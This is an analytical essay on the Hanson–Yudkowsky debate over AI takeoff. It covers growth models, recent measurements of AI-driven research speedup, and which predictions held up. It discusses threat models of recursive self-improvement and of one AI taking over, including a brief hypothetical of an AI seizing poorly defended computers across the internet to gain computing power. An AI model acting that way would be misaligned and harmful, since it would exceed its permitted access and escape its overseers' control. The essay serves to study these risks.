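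So Hanson's own framework allows the kind of runaway growth that he found unpersuasive in Yudkowsky's. He also explains that he assumed diminishing returns partly to rule out growth faster than exponential, since steady exponential growth fits the last half century. That is reasonable for a model of the recent past, but it means the paper isn't evidence that machine minds would keep growth exponential. The accelerating version isn't evidence against this either, because a change of 0.001 in one parameter determines whether growth accelerates, and nobody can measure these parameters that precisely.

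Neither model supports a foom in one project. Yudkowsky's model speeds up a whole civilization, including its customers, investors and factories, and Hanson's adds up the output of a whole economy. Neither includes rival projects, so neither can show one project pulling ahead of the others. The individual minds also never become smarter in either model.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Hanson's main objection to the mathematics was a general one, that anyone can get a curve that shoots to infinity by picking two factors that help each other and ignoring diminishing returns. In "Wrapping Up", he wrote that dozens of factors usually develop together, many speeding one another up, and that the total nearly always shows plain exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. For a real foom, he argued, the feedback between factors would have to be much stronger than everything working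 against it.

Suppose that, in Moore's Researchers, each doubling of chip speed takes twice as much research as the one before. The researchers need 18 months of experienced time for the first doubling, 36 for the second and 72 for the third. But they also think twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes 18 calendar months, and growth is exactly exponential. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as much research as the last, the calendar time per doubling shrinks by a quarter each time and adds up to six years, after which the model again diverges. If each needs three times as much, progress slows down. All three cases have the same feedback loop, and the outcome depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

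Yudkowsky made this the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that appears near the end of the debate book. He calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability an AI or a population of AIs gains by using its existing ability to make larger, faster or better-designed minds.

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth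 of a second. Growth therefore depends on how soon each return comes as well as how large it is. An AI might gain quickly from rewriting its software, but it would gain slowly from building a chip factory.

Yudkowsky sketches three cases. If k is well below one, the result is a "fizzle", in which most problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one. If k is slightly above one, AIs add gradually to a world economy that already grows exponentially. This is close to Hanson's view, and Yudkowsky cites Hanson's forecast of doubling times between a month and a year. If k is far above one, and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

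For the third case, he argues that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also points out that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in bigger or faster brains. The second point partly answers Hanson's objection, because the record of exponential growth comes entirely from an economy without this feedback loop, but the point doesn't establish how strong the loop would be. The evolutionary evidence is about how long natural selection took to improve brains, and an AI improving itself would be doing a different kind of search.

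Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate k as Fermi did. He proposes that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve and say which curves the historical record rules out, something neither he nor Hanson had done in 2008.

### AI that does AI research

Researchers can now measure parts of the loop. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Among other things, it measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded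 the result on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The index measures who does the work, so it could rise to 100% without research going any faster if AI did the same things at the same speed as the people it replaced. Since Claude does the grading, the trend is probably more informative than the exact level.

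METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

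Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain it. The 80% figure allows a rough version of the Intel test. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so removing AI would slow progress by more than a third. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel would lose about one month in eighteen if it had to use ten-year-old computers. By his test, AI research now has a far stronger feedback loop than chip design had in 2008.

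That still doesn't establish compounding. METR finds a steeper slope in one period than in an earlier one, but a single large bond would also produce that. Showing compounding would require a slope that keeps rising as the AIs improve. A similar jump also happened before, when AI was leading almost none of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

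METR looked for bottlenecks and strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration and saw none, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is the most direct evidence so far against Hanson's "muting effects", but Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the published version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary, METR also found that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic likewise says of an AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet".

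### Whether experiments hold it back

Waiting for experiments, which need computing power, is the modern version of Yudkowsky's problem with sensors and manipulators. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth consider AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development. If such systems could keep improving software on existing hardware, they would avoid the delay of building chip factories. But they could do this only if extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

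The 2025 study *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to settle this with data from four leading labs, but its two ways of fitting the data give opposite answers. Research labour can largely replace computing power in the first but not in the second, which accounts for frontier experiments growing as the models do.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure how much an AI gets out of each hour of computing. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each participant chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip made for AI work. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This kind of efficiency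 has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

If computing power is the bottleneck, this kind of improvement would ease it, because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them on a machine twice as fast. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results and found no acceleration there. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach a good human result much sooner than earlier ones did, but progress in how far they get beyond it has not sped up in the same way, which looks more like faster work than compounding.

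They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. The tasks also had quick, clear scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

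Jaffe and Sherburn then connect their result to an estimate of something very like Yudkowsky's k. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) calculated that for progress in algorithms to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index must add at least about 17% to research effort. From reported speedups, they estimated that each point actually adds about 9%. But this estimate counts only AI's ability to do more research work for the same computing cost, and leaves out its ability to choose better experiments.

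Adding this second effect changes the answer. If the trend in TasteVal holds in real laboratories, each point on the index makes the computing used for experiments about 16% more productive. In a lab where AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget.

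## Insight, sharing and locality: what happened after 2008

Even if AI research starts to sustain itself, one project may not keep the gains. Whether it does depends on factors that neither growth model covers, such as where an AI gets its knowledge, whether rivals can copy it, and how much a small team can do with a good idea. Yudkowsky and Hanson both made predictions about these factors that people can now check.

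In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) went through the roughly 700-page debate book and asked, for each prediction, whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. Hanson did slightly better by that standard, though not on Cyc or brain emulation.

### Cyc and learning from text

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-entered store of commonsense knowledge. Lenat planned to keep entering facts until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected serious AI projects to import its contents, and he expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing, because Cyc is much easier to parse. One reader asked whether anybody seriously pictured an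 AI that skipped Cyc and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

Something very like that happened. To build a language model, developers train a neural network (a program made of many simple units whose connections change with training) to predict the next bit of text across a large share of what people have written. Cyc has about 25 million axioms and its company still has customers, according to 1a3orn, but the leading models don't use it. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky had been right to give it no chance.

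Yudkowsky's reasons have held up less well than his verdict. He wrote that nobody can get knowledge into a computer as English statements, even by turning the words into tokens. Developers now turn text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words. These numbers mean as little to an untrained model as the random symbols Yudkowsky wanted to swap into Cyc, and the model has to learn how they relate from the way they are used. One of Hanson's readers had pointed out why this might be possible. A long enough coded message has only one sensible solution, and a large enough body of statements may likewise allow only one sensible reading of its symbols. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that it takes a learning algorithm to find that reading, and that Cyc had nothing like it.

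Hanson made a broader prediction in "Shared AI Wins", where he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't how a baby grows up. Hanson answered that babies start life with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them many things. He said that anyone who builds an AI will have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

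That is a good description of training on text. Hanson was wrong about how hard it would be, since a fairly plain architecture trained on a simple prediction task can learn a great deal. But text is less raw than camera footage, because people have already decided what was worth writing down. The success of language models supports Hanson's view that content is valuable, but it also suggests that his preferred way of collecting it was wrong.

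### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without most of this inheritance. In their in-person debate in 2011, he pointed out that a better architecture let humans overtake other animals that had a head start of millions of years. Hanson imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest. He said everyone else would still outcompete them because of all that society has built up.

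In 2017 Yudkowsky got striking evidence for his view when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It became stronger than the versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result, after three days of learning. He thought Hanson was relying on such knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains in many fields at once. He admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, but noted that people have the same information about Go and still needed centuries. If Hanson now believed that the wider world holds facts that even a very fast mind can't learn quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down, because the world would end if it were false.

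Hanson thought this was a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. That's a reasonable reply. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games at no risk and learn from every one. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a company or curing a disease. 1a3orn notes that DeepMind's later StarCraft II player first had to learn from human games. 1a3orn says the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 player, but that one learned from scratch by self-play. Language models, the most general systems so far, depend on human writing more heavily than any game-playing program depended on human games.

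However, developers now also train language models by having them attempt mathematics and programming problems and using a computer to check the answers. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, and it works well beyond board games.

### AI before ems

Hanson thought brain emulations (ems) were somewhat more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. In November 2008 he wrote that reasonable trend projections put ems two to six decades away, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that their own goal was many decades off. Yudkowsky expected AI first but wouldn't name a decade. AI is plainly ahead. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and 1a3orn judged in 2023 that ems looked as distant as they had in 2008. Hanson was wrong about AI because he trusted the older researchers, but his forecast for ems hasn't failed yet, since two to six decades from 2008 runs from 2028 to 2068.

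1a3orn counts this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men were so unsure of their predicted dates. It weakens Hanson's reassurances more than his economics. His growth model needs cheap substitutes for workers, which needn't come from scanned brains. But in "Wrapping Up" he also said that a takeover by one AI seemed less of a concern with ems around, because AIs would have less of a hardware advantage, and builders could model them on ems and match their values to human ones more reliably. Without ems, neither protection is available now.

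### Shared methods

Hanson did much better on sharing. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine any two AI projects of 2008 exchanging what they had learned, and he expected this to get harder before it got easier as AI grew more sophisticated. He also thought it would be far easier for an AI to change its own code than to sell the change to another AI "written on different source code". He said it was up to Hanson to show why things would be different in future. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as those of other technologies had.

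AI developers settled on the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that lets each part of an input draw on the other parts. The same basic design handles text, images and speech, so an improvement in one area often helps in the others, and helps competitors too. Developers also take networks that have learned to recognize images or represent sentences and adapt them to new jobs at a fraction of the original cost. Sometimes they can average the internal numbers of two models and get a working mixture of both. 1a3orn calls Hanson "the clear winner" on this point.

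Some commenters would have said Yudkowsky was right on this point. Averaging generally works only for models that began as the same network and shared their early training, so developers can't simply transfer knowledge between two language models that were trained separately. Companies also train many new models from scratch, which looks more like Yudkowsky's prediction than Hanson's community of developers sharing modules. Developers can, however, train one model on another's output, and hobbyists did this to give open models some of GPT-4's abilities. Yudkowsky had said that two AIs would need a special language for sharing knowledge, but human language has worked fairly well.

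So Yudkowsky had a point about the insides of trained models, but for locality the methods matter more. A rival doesn't need the leader's exact network if it can build a similar one with the help of published papers, former employees and the leader's own output. The AIs that now do part of the research at companies like Anthropic probably don't change this. When one of them finds a better way to train models, the result is ordinary code that should also work for a competitor that gets hold of it. Secrecy can keep the code from competitors for a while, but Yudkowsky described a different barrier.

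### Computers and insights

The day before "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky published "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which lists ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence. One is to work out how many operations a second the brain performs, raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer to match, and run the best available neural networks on it. He allowed that copying the brain, or rerunning evolution on a huge computer, would work eventually, but he didn't say the same of the neural networks. The AI industry has since done something very close to the plan he mocked. His complaint that the builders wouldn't understand the result has proved more accurate.

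He also thought hardware was barely a constraint. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", could run a mind about as formidable as a human one, though he called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by today's standards, takes up 3.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. That is about a hundred times the memory of a good desktop in 1996.

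AlexNet, an image-recognition network, started the current boom in 2012 largely because its creators wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. According to 1a3orn, the computing used in training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. If that began in 2012, it amounts to sixteen doublings, or about a 65,000-fold increase. Hanson's writing from 2011 describes that decade well. He wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing resources.

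Some commenters doubted that more chips would have achieved much without better ideas. If researchers in 2008 had received today's chips, they would still have had to invent the transformer. If they had received today's papers instead, they could have started on small versions immediately and known what hardware to buy. Another commenter pointed out that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the trained model may fit on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that models of that size are much weaker and don't keep learning.

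Yudkowsky says that researchers need so much computing because of their cognitive limitations, and that nothing basic in computer science requires it. Nobody can refute this, since nobody knows what the best possible program for a 1996 desktop could do. But a forecast of how people will build AI has to account for those limitations.

It is less clear how much of the progress came from a few big ideas. In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were missing, and thought there might be only one or two important ones. Hanson had compared minds to cities, which work well because people got many details right, and he didn't believe that a theory of cities would suddenly put one city far ahead of the rest. 1a3orn sides with Hanson and cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A commenter replied that the main difference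 was a lot more computing, plus the engineering to make it work at that scale. Hanson also thought that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. That is consistent with either view, because under some power laws the few large ones make up most of the total.

The need for hardware weakens one of Yudkowsky's routes to a foom. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined a slowly improving AI on a thousand processors that takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, gaining thousands of times more computing power within minutes. An AI that already runs in one of the world's largest computing centers could not increase its computing power that much by the same means. Yudkowsky later wrote that he found this case hard to analyze, because he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware".

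### Fast and local

A takeoff can be fast without being local, since all the AI projects could advance quickly together and leave everybody else behind. One project could also build up a commanding lead over many years, which would make the takeoff local but slow.

Four days into the debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Very unequal resources widen the gap, as does a contest in which one win helps a firm win the next. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products narrow it. Yudkowsky agreed with every item, so both men had accepted the list as a standard before the evidence came in.

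The leading AI companies use similar designs, hire each other's staff and depend on the same few chipmakers, which narrows the gaps between them. They also spend sums that hardly anyone else can match, and their products help pay for the next round of chips, which widens their lead over everyone else. So far the narrowing forces have been strong enough to stop any one project from pulling far ahead. Several companies sell models of broadly comparable ability, others release models that anyone can download, and no obscure project has overtaken the world. Events up to late 2026 favour Hanson on locality, which he called the real sticking point.

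A company's lead may not show in its public products, though, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. Once AI does much of the research, the internal model matters more than the public one. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up more than developers as a whole could mean that Anthropic is starting to pull away or that it is catching up.

Faster growth can also turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose a rival trails by six months. If output doubles every 15 years, the leader produces about 2% more. If it doubles every month, the slow end of Hanson's forecast, the leader produces 64 times as much. With a full year's lead, about the most Hanson could imagine for the first team to make an em, the factor would be about 4,000. Hanson was forecasting growth for a whole economy, though, and the lag may shrink as everything else speeds up, especially if AIs do the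 copying. But if catching up still requires people to change jobs and companies to build data centers, a fast takeoff will be harder to keep widely shared than Hanson suggested.

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky also made predictions that could prove him wrong, sorting possible futures into those his analysis allowed and those it ruled out. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers with partial insight would build a mind that did a number of things very well but couldn't do AI theory, and would improve it fairly smoothly to average human ability. He said this would count against him to some degree, and it is close to what happened with language models until about 2025. He ruled out researchers continuing this smooth progress past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion.

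Yudkowsky has since said that his strong prediction applies to minds well above the level of John von Neumann, and that he is less sure about anything lower. Today's models beat experts at some research tasks but still need people for the most important parts of training a model, so they haven't clearly reached the level his prediction covers.

### Who was right?

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn thinks a reader could reasonably score the debate as anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson, depending on how much each topic counts. 1a3orn also argues that Hanson's successes on standards and sharing came from well-tested economic ideas, while Yudkowsky's failures on computing came from abstractions that he had fitted to human evolution himself. That is fair to those examples, but Hanson reached his mistaken views on Cyc and ems in much the same careful way, by relying on an experienced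 builder, expert opinion and trend lines.

Yudkowsky thinks the evidence since 2008 favors him over Hanson, largely because the new systems are so general. In 2008 he described what he took to be Hanson's scenario, in which many specialized AIs trade skills and none can do everything a person can. He found this as odd as an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He argued that an AI able to replace a human in biology research could also learn many other jobs. GPT-3 and its successors fit his picture much better, since a single training process prepares each of them for a huge range of tasks. He later said that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more than he had been arguing.

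That is partly an admission of error, since a forecast that misses in the direction away from an opponent's view is still wrong. 1a3orn searched the debate for the argument about simple architectures that Yudkowsky remembers making, and couldn't find it stated clearly. GPT-3 also got its breadth from training on human writing with very large computers, and Hanson had said the abilities would come from content and computing.

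One reviewer of 1a3orn's post was harsher on both men, writing that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has come, it might have been astrology all along. That criticism is too strong for the predictions about Cyc and hardware, which were clear enough to be proved wrong. It applies better to the argument over content and architecture, because those terms are so loose that each man's supporters can claim language models as evidence for his side.

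Hanson's and Yudkowsky's overall outlooks still differ widely. In 2023, 1a3orn put Hanson's estimate of the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. After readers objected, 1a3orn added that the two men seem to mean different things by "doom".
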